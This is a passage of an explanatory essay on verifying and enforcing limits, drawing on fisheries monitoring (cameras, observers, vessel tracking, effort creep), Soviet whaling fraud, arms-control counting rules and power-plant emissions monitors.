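Nobody watches most of the footage. Within two weeks of landing, reviewers choose about 10% of the trip's fishing events at random, usually one or two, and count the fish. If their numbers match the skipper's within a set tolerance, the whole logbook becomes the official record. Reviewers also compare the logbook with the count at the dock, in case the crew logged fish honestly and then dumped them or used them as bait. A skipper's results help to decide how much of the footage reviewers watch, as EDF's *Catch Shares & Monitoring Systems* (2011) describes. (EDF is the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group.)

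If the logbook fails, the vessel may have to pay for a review of all the footage, and then for an observer on its next trip. At Stebbins's average rates, full review of a ten-day trip would add about C$3,000, and an observer on another ten-day trip about C$6,000.

The sample is small, but it gives much better odds of detection than a patrol does. If a skipper falsifies the entries for two of a trip's 20 fishing events and reviewers watch two events, they have a 19% chance of picking at least one with a false entry. Over five such trips, the chance rises to 66%. If the skipper falsifies every entry, reviewers are certain to check a false one. Stanley and colleagues compare the audit to a police radar trap, whose main purpose is to make people slow down.

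A crew could under-report its catch and still stay within the tolerances. Suppose each check allows a 5% discrepancy and a crew catches 1,000 rockfish. The skipper logs 950, the crew dumps another 5% before reaching port, and the checker counts about 902. The true catch is 11% higher than that count, but each discrepancy is small enough to pass.

Stanley and colleagues compared three counts of yelloweye rockfish caught in the year to March 2009. Skippers logged 72,384 fish and dockside checkers counted 72,152. Reviewers watched footage of 2,968 of the year's 24,916 fishing events, and scaling up their counts gave an estimate of 71,666. The 95% confidence limits on that estimate run from about 52,000 to 94,000, so the close match is partly luck, and the estimate on its own can't rule out a catch 30% above the official one.

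The direct comparison is stronger evidence. In the events that reviewers watched, skippers had logged 8,099 yelloweye and reviewers counted 8,101. No skipper knew in advance which events the reviewers would choose. Together with the near match between logbooks and dock counts, this makes widespread cheating of the 5% kind unlikely. Fishermen who had helped design the system predicted this, saying it was hard enough to count accurately and pass the audit without also trying to understate the catch.

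Staff from the government and the monitoring company helped write the study, but a later thesis, *Validation of Hook-and-Line Catch Estimates*, also found the catch data good for most of the species it examined, though it raised doubts about the accuracy of the video counts. Missing footage is another weakness. In the year of the yelloweye test, 6% of trips had no events reviewed, sometimes because equipment broke down. A skipper who wanted to hide catch would benefit from such a gap. The Nature Conservancy's *Accurately estimating catch* (2025) recommends monitoring every vessel and reviewing at least 20% of fishing activity, twice British Columbia's rate.

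The results for hooks and traps may not apply to trawlers, which land far more fish at a time. British Columbia's trawlers used to carry an observer on every trip. Pacific Wild, a campaign group, reports that cameras replaced the observers in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that reviewers also normally watch only 10% of the trawlers' footage.

### New England: estimating from a sample

Most New England groundfish boats belong to sectors, which are groups of permit holders who share an annual quota for each stock. For years, observers went on only a minority of these boats' trips, and the government estimated discards on the rest largely from what those observers saw.

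Estimating a fleet's discards from observed trips works if crews behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose they discard 5% of their catch with an observer aboard and 15% without one. If observers cover 15% of trips, the estimated discard rate for the fleet is 5%, but the true rate is 13.5%. With 40% coverage, the true rate is 11% and the estimate is still 5%. A bigger sample makes the estimate less variable, but the error caused by the difference between observed and unobserved trips disappears only at full coverage.

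Holland, Kerr and colleagues (2019), in *Scientific and Statistical Committee Sub-Panel Peer Review Report*, examined four attempts to test whether New England crews behaved differently with an observer aboard. The cleanest compared sets of three trips that the same boat made within 45 days. In some sets only the middle trip carried an observer, and in others none did. This separates the effect of the observer from differences between boats and, for the most part, between seasons. The analysts looked at eight measures, including catch, revenue and trip length, separately for trawls and gillnets and for each of four periods.

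Many of the differences between observed and unobserved trips were statistically significant. With either gear, boats landed less fish and earned less money when an observer was aboard. Shorter trips may explain part of this, and the reviewers wanted the figures adjusted for trip length before anyone judged the size of the effect.

Another analysis estimated when crews would save money by discarding fish. For example, if cod sells for $2 a pound and quota to cover it costs $2.50 to lease, a crew loses 50 cents on every pound it lands. On average, the price of fish exceeded the cost of quota for every stock, but on some trips it did not, notably for cod and yellowtail flounder. A third analysis used data from observed trips to model cod catches on unobserved ones. The predictions differed from the official figures in a way that suggested some cod had gone unreported.

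The reviewers concluded from the four analyses together that there was an observer effect and that official discard estimates were probably too low. None of the analyses could establish how many tonnes were missing.

EDF's *NOAA Report* cites letters from September 2018 in which the agency admitted that observers had been on only 6 to 7% of trips, against a target of 15%. NOAA Fisheries (2021) set a coverage target of 40% for 2021. Its staff had calculated that 33% would keep random sampling error within bounds for every stock, but that calculation doesn't account for changes in behaviour.

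The target then rose to 99% in May 2022, before NOAA Fisheries cut it to 80% in November (*Revised Groundfish Sector At-Sea Monitoring Coverage Target for Fishing Year 2022*, 2022) and later raised it to 90% (NOAA Fisheries, 2023). The preliminary target for 2026 is 100%, and boats may use cameras with a logbook audit instead of an observer if their sector has an approved programme. Low coverage remains normal in some other American fisheries. Hawaii's deep-set longline boats, for example, have an observer rate of 7% in 2026 while NOAA Fisheries expands the use of cameras (NOAA Fisheries, 2025).

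New England's high monitoring targets depend on federal money that reimburses the industry for its costs. The Northeast Seafood Coalition (2020), which represents more than 170 fishing businesses, opposed full coverage because it did not believe Congress would keep paying. The fishery earns only about $40 million a year at the dock.

### Carlos Rafael's false labels

Better estimates of discards help little if the landing records are false. Carlos Rafael, a New Bedford businessman nicknamed the Codfather, owned one of the region's largest groundfish fleets and the company that bought its fish. Between 2012 and January 2016, he misreported about 783,000 pounds (355 tonnes) of fish. He recorded cod, sole and other species with tight quotas as haddock or another plentiful species.

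Officials could compare a boat's catch report with the dealer's report of what he had bought, but Rafael controlled both reports, so they matched. An oil run ticket is fairly trustworthy because the buyer and seller have opposing interests, and Rafael's sales lacked that safeguard. New England also had no rule like British Columbia's requiring an independent checker to see every landing.

Rafael's scheme came to light when he tried to sell his business to undercover tax agents posing as criminals. He told them how he relabelled fish and sold some of it for cash. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a 46-month prison sentence. In 2019 he agreed to pay a $3 million civil penalty and leave commercial fishing. His misreporting also made the records of Sector IX, to which his boats belonged, unreliable, so one of the four analyses of observers had to leave that sector out.

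### Observers as witnesses

Most American observers collect data for scientists and have no duty to report violations, but those on groundfish boats off Alaska are required to report them. Porter (2010), in *Fisheries observers as enforcement assets*, used enforcement records and survey data to study the effect of this duty. The Alaskan observers reported more violations than observers elsewhere, and they reported illegal discards, which officers at the dock or on patrol rarely detect.

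*Compliance and Enforcement in Fisheries Management* (Parker, 2010) summarises the larger project on fisheries enforcement that included this study. Researchers examined more than 8,000 closed enforcement actions and surveyed 1,295 fishermen. The Coast Guard often reported that over 97% of the boats it boarded were complying, a much higher figure than the fishermen gave, partly because crews could predict when an inspection was coming. The researchers estimated that the Coast Guard spent about $8.4 million for each violation that ended in a penalty.

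An observer's report doesn't guarantee a penalty either. Porter found that prosecutors took up a smaller share of the cases reported by observers than of those found by officers, apparently not because the observers had made mistakes. Faunce, Smith and colleagues repeated the comparison with later records in *Fisheries observers as enforcement assets* (2023). Between 2001 and 2006, 324 of 897 cases (36%) ended in a penalty. Between 2015 and 2020, 199 of about 2,700 cases (7%) did, even though observers spent 20% more days at sea.

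If those rates applied to a serious offence with a $10,000 fine, the expected penalty would have dropped from about $3,600 to $740, even with an observer watching. But the mix of cases had changed. Faunce and colleagues, who work for the observer programme and the enforcement office, blame the growing number of rules. Observers now have more than 400 to consider and are told to report when in doubt, so investigators receive many minor or incomplete cases. This explanation is plausible, though the number of penalties fell too.

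Using observers to enforce quotas can also damage the scientific data they collect. Crews are less likely to behave normally in front of someone who may get them fined. Enforcement officers also want observers on the boats most likely to cheat, while scientists need a random sample. Putting an observer on every trip removes the sampling problem, but it doesn't stop a crew from interfering with the count.

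In May 2015, for example, one group of trawlers in the Gulf of Alaska unexpectedly reached its limit for Chinook salmon caught by accident, and its season ended seven months early. Everyone on board knew that the observers' counts could close the fishery. The following year, observers filed many more reports of crews failing to keep salmon for counting, denying observers access to the fish, or interfering with the count.

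### Pay and safety

The fishing industry often pays for its own monitoring. In the late 1990s, according to Karp and McElderry, it covered about 80% of the cost of Alaska's groundfish observers, and vessel owners hired them through private contractors. The government trained and certified the observers, but owners could choose the contractor. Since 2013, boats that carry an observer only on some trips have paid a fee, and the government hires the contractor. Boats with full coverage still arrange their own observers, and NOAA Fisheries (2026) expects them to account for 17,461 of this year's 22,110 monitored days off Alaska. In British Columbia's hook-and-trap fleet, the industry paid about 75% of the C$2.6 million annual cost of monitoring.

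Whoever pays them, observers may spend weeks at sea with people who could lose money from an accurate report. Faunce and colleagues cite national surveys in which about half of American observers said they had experienced harassment. Observers may keep quiet because they fear reprisals or losing future work. *An evaluation of Regional Fisheries Management Organization at-sea compliance monitoring* (Ewell, Hocevar and colleagues, 2020) reports that many observers in international fisheries have disappeared from their vessels, and Greenpeace US (2020) reports that some have been victims of killings at work. In April 2023 a Portuguese observer had to leave a vessel in the north-west Atlantic after alleged harassment. The case prompted the study described in World Fishing's *The importance of protecting fisheries observers*.

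Such threats are first of all a danger to the observers, but they also affect the count. An observer who fears the crew may record fewer discards, and the low figure will look like good compliance.

### The European discard ban

The European Union's landing obligation bans most discarding of quota species. It began to apply in 2015 and covered all quota species by 2019, with exemptions. Crews must bring the fish ashore and count them against their quotas. They can't sell undersized fish for people to eat, so obeying the rule uses quota and hold space for fish that earn very little.

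Crews have reported landing far fewer undersized fish than scientific sampling suggests they catch. The European Commission's audits of several countries found that substantial unrecorded discarding continued and that governments had not done enough to enforce the ban on it. Nobody has a reliable total for discards, partly because the ban gave crews a new reason to discard only when no observer was aboard.

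Under the EU's 2023 revision of its fisheries control law, vessels at least 18 metres long must carry cameras from 10 January 2028 if the Commission considers their fleet at high risk of breaking the landing obligation. The requirement does not cover smaller boats, which make up the great majority of the EU's fleet.

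## Tracking vessels and limiting fishing effort

Recording where a boat goes costs much less than observers, cameras and dockside checks, which are expensive because somebody has to look at the fish. A vessel monitoring system (VMS) is a satellite device that regularly reports a fishing vessel's position to the authorities. American officials first tried it on Hawaii's longline boats in 1994, and the Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Vessel Monitoring System Reimbursement Program (VMS)* reports that the national programme has more than 4,000 vessels.

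### How the system works

The vessel monitoring unit is a sealed box on the boat with a satellite navigation receiver and a transmitter. Where American rules require one, the owner must install a government-approved model (Federal Register, 2020). The transmitter sends the vessel's identity and position, with the date and time, to a communications satellite. The satellite relays the report to a station on land, which passes it to the enforcement office. According to *Vessel Monitoring System Program*, a government description of the system, a boat typically reports once an hour, and more often in some situations.

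The time between position reports affects whether a vessel can enter a closed area undetected. Suppose a trawler reports from one nautical mile outside the area and then heads in at 10 knots. It crosses the line after six minutes. With hourly reports, it can spend 48 minutes inside and return to its starting point by the next report, so it will appear not to have moved. With reports every ten minutes, it can't get in and out between reports.

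Officials can warn a skipper who is in or approaching a closed area if the vessel's tracking unit can receive messages, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *NMFS Should Take a Number of Actions to Strengthen Fisheries Enforcement* (2003). A skipper who has been warned cannot easily claim to have entered by mistake. A missing position report should also prompt an alert, although the cause may be a broken antenna.

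Regulators therefore need rules for lost signals. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) recommend tamper-proof units, backups and penalties for vessels that fail to report. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Regional Vessel Monitoring Information*, a skipper who has switched off a boat's unit in port must turn it on again and declare the planned activity before leaving the dock. Like the East Texas oil certificates, this is a check made in advance. Skippers may also try spoofing, which the eCFR, the online code of American federal regulations, defines as reporting a false position or identity.

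In 2003 a vessel tracking unit cost $2,500 to $6,000, plus $750 for installation and about $1,750 a year to run. If the equipment lasts five years and the boat spends 100 days a year at sea, tracking costs $24 to $31 per day at sea, compared with $710 for an observer on a New England groundfish boat. The inspectors also reported that the enforcement office needed one technician for every 300 vessels and one agent for every 750, so 4,000 vessels would require about 14 technicians and six agents.

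### What a position can prove

A position report is good evidence of where a boat was at a given time, which dockside checks can't provide. If an area is closed to all vessels, being there is an offence, and the report comes close to proving it. If boats may cross the area but not fish in it, the prosecutor also has to show that the crew was fishing.

A vessel's track can make it more or less likely that the vessel was fishing. Trawlers usually tow their nets at 3 or 4 knots and travel between fishing grounds at about 10, so a boat that covers three nautical miles in an hour may well be fishing, but its crew may instead be mending a net or waiting out bad weather. Computer programs make similar inferences from a vessel's movements and type of gear. *Fishing effort dynamics around the Galápagos Marine Reserve* notes that these programs have trouble with boats that use several kinds of gear.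 Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit group that maps fishing worldwide, calls the activity it detects "apparent" fishing.

Managers can write rules that suit this kind of evidence. The inspectors recommended large closed areas with straight boundaries and no exemptions. Vessels that need to cross should stow their gear and keep to marked lanes, so that patrols can concentrate on any boat that leaves its lane.

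A vessel's track doesn't show what it caught. Two trawlers can follow the same course at the same speed while one catches two tonnes of haddock and the other catches five tonnes of cod. Position data can reveal a false logbook entry if the skipper reports fish from an area the boat never visited. But if the boat fished on both sides of a boundary, the data can't show how much of the catch came from each side.

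### Boats missing from public tracking

VMS reports go to governments, which seldom share them. Most public maps of fishing rely instead on the automatic identification system (AIS). Ships broadcast their positions by AIS to avoid collisions, and satellites can pick up the messages. Many fishing boats don't have to carry AIS, and some that do can legally switch it off. A boat missing from AIS may still be reporting to its own government by VMS.

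*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud, to look for vessels missing from AIS data. The images, taken from 2017 to 2021, covered more than 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. Software detected vessels 23.1 million times and used their length and surroundings to classify them as fishing or non-fishing with about 90% accuracy. The researchers then compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions. Between 72 and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the AIS data, compared with 21 to 30% of other vessels.

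The radar detected more than 95% of vessels longer than 50 metres and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but it missed most of those under 15 metres. Small boats are less likely to carry AIS, so the untracked share in the waters studied is probably higher than estimated. The images do not cover most of the open ocean, where an estimated 60 to 90% of fishing vessels use AIS.

From 2017 to 2019, the densest fishing in the world was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, at about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. Public tracking had missed this activity. It peaked each May, when China bans fishing in its own waters. The radar also detected an average of more than five untracked fishing vessels a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve and more than 20 in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park.

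Satellite radar could help a patrol decide where to look, but it would be a poor way to enforce a quota. An image shows a vessel's approximate length but not its name, and the satellites generally passed over a place only about once every six days.

In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) studied boats that do carry AIS. They searched 3.7 billion messages from 2017 to 2019 for gaps that looked deliberate, and found more than 55,000 in waters over 50 nautical miles from shore. These gaps hid 3.2 to 6% of the vessels' activity; the lower figure counts at most two weeks of each gap. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* puts the hidden share in that region at 6 to 19%, but that includes gaps caused by technical faults and poor reception.

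Crews switch off AIS for various reasons. Tuna boats have switched it off in areas with many pirates. American trawlers did so off Alaska, probably to hide good fishing grounds from competitors, while their VMS units kept reporting to the government. Other crews seem to have done it to hide illegal fishing. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally.

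The two studies cover different waters, so their percentages can't be added together, but boats that never broadcast appear to be a much larger gap in tracking than boats that sometimes stop. The boats that never broadcast may also include more of the worst offenders. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* reports that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on a list of known illegal fishing vessels broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021. None of these figures measures how many boats evade VMS.

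### Counting days at sea

Once officials know when each boat leaves port and returns, they can limit its fishing time. Suppose they allow a trawler 100 days, or 2,400 hours, and it makes 20 trips of five days each. If hourly reports fix every departure and return to within an hour, the total error is at most 40 hours, or less than 2%. A day at sea is a clear unit that outsiders can observe and attribute to one boat, and a crew can hide one only by stopping or falsifying the transmitter's reports.

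But an owner can catch more in the same number of days, for example by buying a bigger engine. A regulator can respond by limiting kilowatt-days, the engine's power multiplied by the days at sea, which is how *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* measures effort. A boat that doubled its engine power would then get half as many days. But interviews with French, Danish and Basque crews in *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* suggest that crew size, net length and other things officials don't usually measure can also greatly affect catches.

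One extra rule can sometimes close the most important loophole in a limit on fishing effort. The American Atlantic scallop fishery limits crew size as well as days at sea, because crews open the scallops by hand and a larger crew could process more of them each day.

### Effort creep

Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, explains effort creep with the standard equation for a catch:

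C = q × E × D

C is the number of fish caught, E is the fishing effort and D is the density of fish. Catchability, q, reflects how efficiently each unit of effort catches fish. A limit on days fixes E, but effort creep raises q as equipment and skill improve.

In Australia's northern prawn fishery, satellite navigation raised a boat's fishing power by 4%. Boats that also had a plotter, which displays their tracks on a chart, gained 7% in the first year and 12% by the third as skippers learned to use it. Skippers can also use public AIS data to see where their competitors are fishing, so tracking boats may itself contribute to effort creep.

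If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year, a day at sea after t years has (1 + g)ᵗ times its original fishing power. Setting this equal to 2 gives the time it takes to double:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies of fishing power in 2019. The University of British Columbia, where they work, summarised the result as average growth of 2% a year, so that fishing power doubles every 35 years. Hoyle reports that most of their estimates lay between 2 and 4%, and that shorter studies tended to give higher ones. Palomares and Pauly described the pattern with an equation:

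annual growth in % = 13.8 × (length of study in years)^−0.511

The estimated annual growth in fishing power is 2.6% for a study of 26 years and 1.3% for a study of a century. At 2.6%, fishing power doubles in 27 years. *Technological Development and Fisheries Management* finds an average of 3.2% a year. The global fishing database gives 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones.

| Yearly growth | Source of the estimate | Years to double | Days that match 100 of today's in ten years |
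|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Industrial fleets in the global database | 50 | 87 |
| 2% | Palomares and Pauly's average | 35 | 82 |
| 2.6% | Their equation, for a 26-year study | 27 | 77 |
| 3.2% | *Technological Development and Fisheries Management* | 22 | 73 |
| 5% | Small-scale fleets in the global database | 14 | 61 |

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose and carry out their studies. They often conduct short studies because an effective new device has just arrived, which pushes the estimate up. Long studies tend to leave out skippers' growing knowledge and equipment added to old boats, which pushes the estimate down. The estimate also depends on the unit used. If a crew starts hauling its net four times a day instead of three, the catch per day rises, but the catch per haul may not.

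A manager who underestimates how fast a fleet's fishing power is growing will gradually lose control of it. Suppose he cuts fishing days each year to offset 2% annual growth when the true rate is 5%. After ten years, the fleet will have 34% more fishing power than he intended.

Effort creep can also hide the damage, because scientists often judge the size of a stock by the catch per unit of effort. For *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*, Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022) fished with both old and modern traps to measure how much traps in Norway had improved. The records suggest that lobster numbers fell by 70% between 1928 and 2019 without a correction for better traps, and by 92% with one. The corrected figure leaves 8% of the lobsters instead of 30%, which implies that traps became nearly four times as effective, improving by about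 1.5% a year. This is close to the 1.4% that Palomares and Pauly's equation predicts for a study of that length.

To keep the pressure on the fish constant, managers have to reduce permitted effort as catchability rises. *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections* (Scherrer and Galbraith, 2020) simulated the world's fisheries with catchability growing by 5% a year. Under weak regulation, profits rose and catches held steady for a time while fish stocks kept shrinking. The alternative to reducing effort is to ban better equipment. Hoyle cites a study of the Dutch herring fisheries, where the law held back almost all technical change for more than 300 years.

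### When managers still limit effort

An effort limit can be safer than a catch limit when the size of a fish stock is uncertain. Suppose scientists estimate a stock at 1,000 tonnes and managers want the fleet to take 20%. They could set a catch limit of 200 tonnes or limit the fleet to the number of fishing days expected to produce that catch. If the stock is actually 600 tonnes, a fleet that fills the catch limit takes a third of it. Under the effort limit, the fleet would catch about 120 tonnes, which is still 20%.

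This advantage matters most for short-lived animals such as prawns and squid, whose numbers can change greatly from year to year. Australia's northern prawn fishery limits the amount of net and the length of the season, and the Falkland Islands limit effort in their squid fisheries. The protection is weaker for species that gather in dense schools, because boats can keep finding them as the stock declines. If catch per day is proportional to the square root of the stock, halving the stock reduces the daily catch by only 29%, so each day of fishing takes a 41% larger share of the remaining fish.

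Effort limits also suit fisheries that catch many species together, because a crew with fishing days left need not discard fish for lack of quota. And officials can count days even where boats land their catch in distant ports or at too many sites to inspect.

Several of these reasons apply to tuna in the western Pacific, where a group of island countries sells fishing days to foreign fleets under the Vessel Day Scheme. The boats catch several kinds of tuna at once and land much of it far away, but VMS shows how long they spend in each country's waters. Owners don't have to pay for days when their boats weren't fishing, so officials still have to judge whether a boat was fishing or only passing through. The scheme partly adjusts for fishing power by charging boats under 50 metres half a day for each day fished, and those over 80 metres a day and a half, but the charge doesn't rise when an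 owner installs better sonar.

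## Whether a limit can work before the count is reliable

The saying that you can't manage what you can't measure conflates two claims about what a government can't do without a count, which are adopting a limit and enforcing it. But adopting a limit may give people a reason to develop the count, and if so, setting limits early can make sense.

Governments can adopt limits without a reliable count. Texas limited production from the East Texas field almost four years before it had a dependable check on shipments. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, some of which rely on countries to report on themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no standing verification system.

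Still, the lack of a count can prevent a limit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

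### The blue whale unit

Whaling is an unusually good test of whether a limit can be enforced without a reliable count, because researchers now have the official catch figures and, for the largest offender, the true ones. Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. The convention created the International Whaling Commission, which set an annual catch limit for the Antarctic in blue whale units.

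Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, explain that the unit dates from 1931, when its purpose was to limit the supply of whale oil. One blue whale yields about as much oil as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, so:

units = blue + fin ÷ 2 + humpback ÷ 2.5 + sei ÷ 6

In 1955 the Commission agreed on a limit of 15,000 units. Here are two hypothetical ways to fill it:

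| Blue whales | Fin whales | Units | Whales to chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28,000 | 15,000 | 29,000 |
| 3,000 | 24,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |

Both catches produce the same amount of oil and exactly meet the limit, but the second kills three times as many blue whales and requires 2,000 fewer chases. If a chase costs about the same for either species, a gunner who sees a blue whale and a fin whale together should go after the blue. Scarcity gives blue whales little protection, because income from fin whales covers the cost of the voyage and the crew can shoot any blue whale it meets.

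Competition made this worse. The convention prohibited the Commission from dividing the total among countries, so each fleet raced to take as much as it could before the season closed, in what whalers called the "Whaling Olympics". Fleets wanted the most units per day, which gave them a reason to pursue blue whales, since each counted for twice as much as a fin whale.

Even an honest count of units would therefore not have tracked the harm. The total could stay the same while blue whales disappeared and the fleets moved on to fin whales and then sei whales. Any common unit, including one that converts different AI chips into a single measure, carries this risk if the conversion rate leaves out something that matters.

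The Commission began discussing separate limits for each species in 1956, but Norway and the Netherlands strongly opposed them. It adopted such limits for the North Pacific in 1971 and the Antarctic in 1972. Sidney Holt, a scientist who had assessed whale stocks for the Commission, said the argument was won "when there were hardly any 'BWUs' left in the ocean".

### The Soviet Union's two sets of figures

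The count of units wasn't honest either. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, or one in three, out of their reports to the Commission. The gap was widest in the Antarctic:

| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
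| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

At the official conversion rates, the reported catch of blue, fin, humpback and sei whales comes to about 36,700 units and the true catch to about 64,900, or 77% more. The Soviet Union reported more fin whales than it killed, probably to account for some of the oil and meat from whales it couldn't admit to catching. Carlos Rafael similarly recorded cod as haddock.

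The Soviet whaling industry kept accurate catch records for research and administration and sent false ones abroad. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2016) describes a pay system that depended on the accurate records. Whalers earned a 25% bonus for meeting the production target and 60% for beating it by a fifth. The next year's target was often whatever the fleet had just produced, so they had to kill more whales to earn the bonus again.

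Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets too. In 1966 they recorded that one North Pacific fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok*, had caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales in violation of the rules. Two years later, inspectors on the same fleet began the season with strict penalties, and the fleet reached only 57.9% of its monthly target. Moscow then told the inspectors to work with the fleet's managers to fulfil the plan. The inspectors kept a good count, but they answered to the government that was breaking the limit.

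The false figures also led the Commission to make a bad rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reporting many of them as males, so the Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. To shift some of the hunting to the smaller females, it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 metres to 9.2 metres, although the females were already badly depleted.

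### How the fraud came to light

There were many clues that the Soviet catch reports were false. Two Soviet fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks in the two Antarctic seasons from 1959 to 1961, and the shore stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand that hunted the same whales soon had to close. Soviet fleets also returned two metal tags that scientists had shot into humpbacks, but reported that they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. Alexey Solyanik, a Soviet fleet captain, had advised Holt not to waste much time on the Soviet data, and Holt's committee found them so erratic that it left most of them out of its assessments.

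Nobody made a formal accusation at the Commission. Its rules provided for countries to report their own violations but not anyone else's, and Norwegian officials feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the convention.

Proof of the fraud came in November 1993, when Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, described it at a scientific conference. Soviet biologists had preserved secret records, including Dmitriy Tormosov's details of more than 57,000 individual whales. The Commission now uses the corrected Soviet data as its official record, according to *Stretching the truth*, a study of whale lengths.

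By then the count was decades too late to use for enforcement. While the fraud lasted, the limits mainly restrained the countries that obeyed them. Some Norwegian whalers were already arguing in 1960 that the Soviet Union supported strict rules at the Commission because it saw them as restrictions on its competitors.

### Observers on the factory ships

Norway proposed international observers in 1954. The Soviet Union, often with help from Japan, delayed them until 1972. It refused to discuss the plan while Norway and the Netherlands were temporarily outside the convention. Later it demanded a new division of the catch first, and at one point it insisted that observers on its ships come from communist countries. According to an internal report from the 1961–62 season, about 60% of the whales killed by Soviet Antarctic fleets were killed illegally, and the fleets would have to give up that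 catch if observers came aboard.

In the 1971–72 season, the last before observers arrived, Soviet fleets in the Antarctic took 2,134 units against a quota of less than 1,000. Large-scale illegal catches ended once the observers were there. Whales were also getting scarcer, and the Commission introduced separate species limits for the Antarctic in the same year, so the observers may not have been the only cause. But the Soviet fleets had caught more than twice their quota right up to that season. The Soviet Union had also spent years trying to keep observers away, which suggests that it expected them to make a difference.

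Some cheating continued. *What's the catch?* points out that each ship had one observer, who couldn't be on deck 24 hours a day. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, crews distracted observers with fake celebrations and vodka. Some observers also agreed to record three undersized whales as two larger ones, which hid the illegal sizes and one of the three kills.

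The observers had reason to overlook violations. The Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's ships while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan, and Japan had false records of its own to protect. Before 1972, only 2.8% of the female sperm whales caught by one Soviet fleet in the Southern Hemisphere reached the legal length. Japanese fleets hunting the same species there reported that 98.5% of theirs did. An observer from a country that had no whalers and bought no whale meat would have had much less reason to overlook violations.

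### Counting launchers when warheads are hidden

Arms negotiators have sometimes enforced a limit by counting something easier to see than the weapon that worries them. The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. Satellite photographs can show a silo but not how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone.

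The launcher count was reliable, but the number of warheads per launcher could rise. The United States replaced single-warhead missiles with 550 Minuteman III missiles, which could each carry three warheads. The silos still counted as 550 launchers but could now hold 1,650 warheads. This was a form of effort creep, and it happened much faster than in fishing.

Later negotiators dealt with this by agreeing on counting rules. Under the START treaty of 1991, each type of missile counted as a fixed number of warheads, however many an individual missile carried. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 bombs. Such rules give both sides the same count, but both have to accept that it is sometimes wrong.

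New START, signed in 2010, let inspectors check the actual number of warheads on selected missiles. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits, but American inspectors could no longer check on site.

A limit doesn't always need inspectors. After the First World War, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference largely to what spies could see. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss a small excess in tonnage but was confident it would notice a large one. Aircraft factories could switch quickly between civilian and military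 production, so an air limit would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

### Meters in power-station chimneys

The American programme to reduce acid rain is the best example in favour of measuring before imposing a limit. In 1990 Congress set a cap on sulphur dioxide from power stations and divided it into tradable allowances, each worth one ton. It also required plants to install continuous emissions monitors, which the first group had to have more than a year before its limits took effect in January 1995.

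The monitors measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the chimney, in parts per million, and the flow of gas, in cubic feet per hour. The mass of sulphur dioxide is then:

pounds per hour = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × concentration × flow

If a plant's flue gas contains 500 parts per million of sulfur dioxide and flows at 60 million cubic feet an hour, the plant emits 4,980 pounds of sulfur dioxide an hour, or about 2.5 tons. If it runs like this for 8,000 hours a year, its owner needs 19,920 allowances, one for each ton.

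The rules also remove most of the incentive to switch off a monitor. If readings are missing, the power company must substitute values that become less favourable the longer the outage lasts or the less reliable the monitor has been. The company therefore usually has to use extra allowances when a monitor breaks, whereas a fishing crew may gain from footage lost to a broken camera.

In the late 1990s an allowance cost roughly $100 to $200, while the penalty for each excess ton was more than $2,000. Owners also had to make up the excess from the following year's allowances. Detection was almost certain, so cheating made no financial sense, and nearly every plant complied. Congress had adopted the cap before most of the meters were installed, but nobody had to enforce it until they were. Power stations are an easy case, though, because they are large, stay in one place and have known owners.

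### Why some weapons are harder to check

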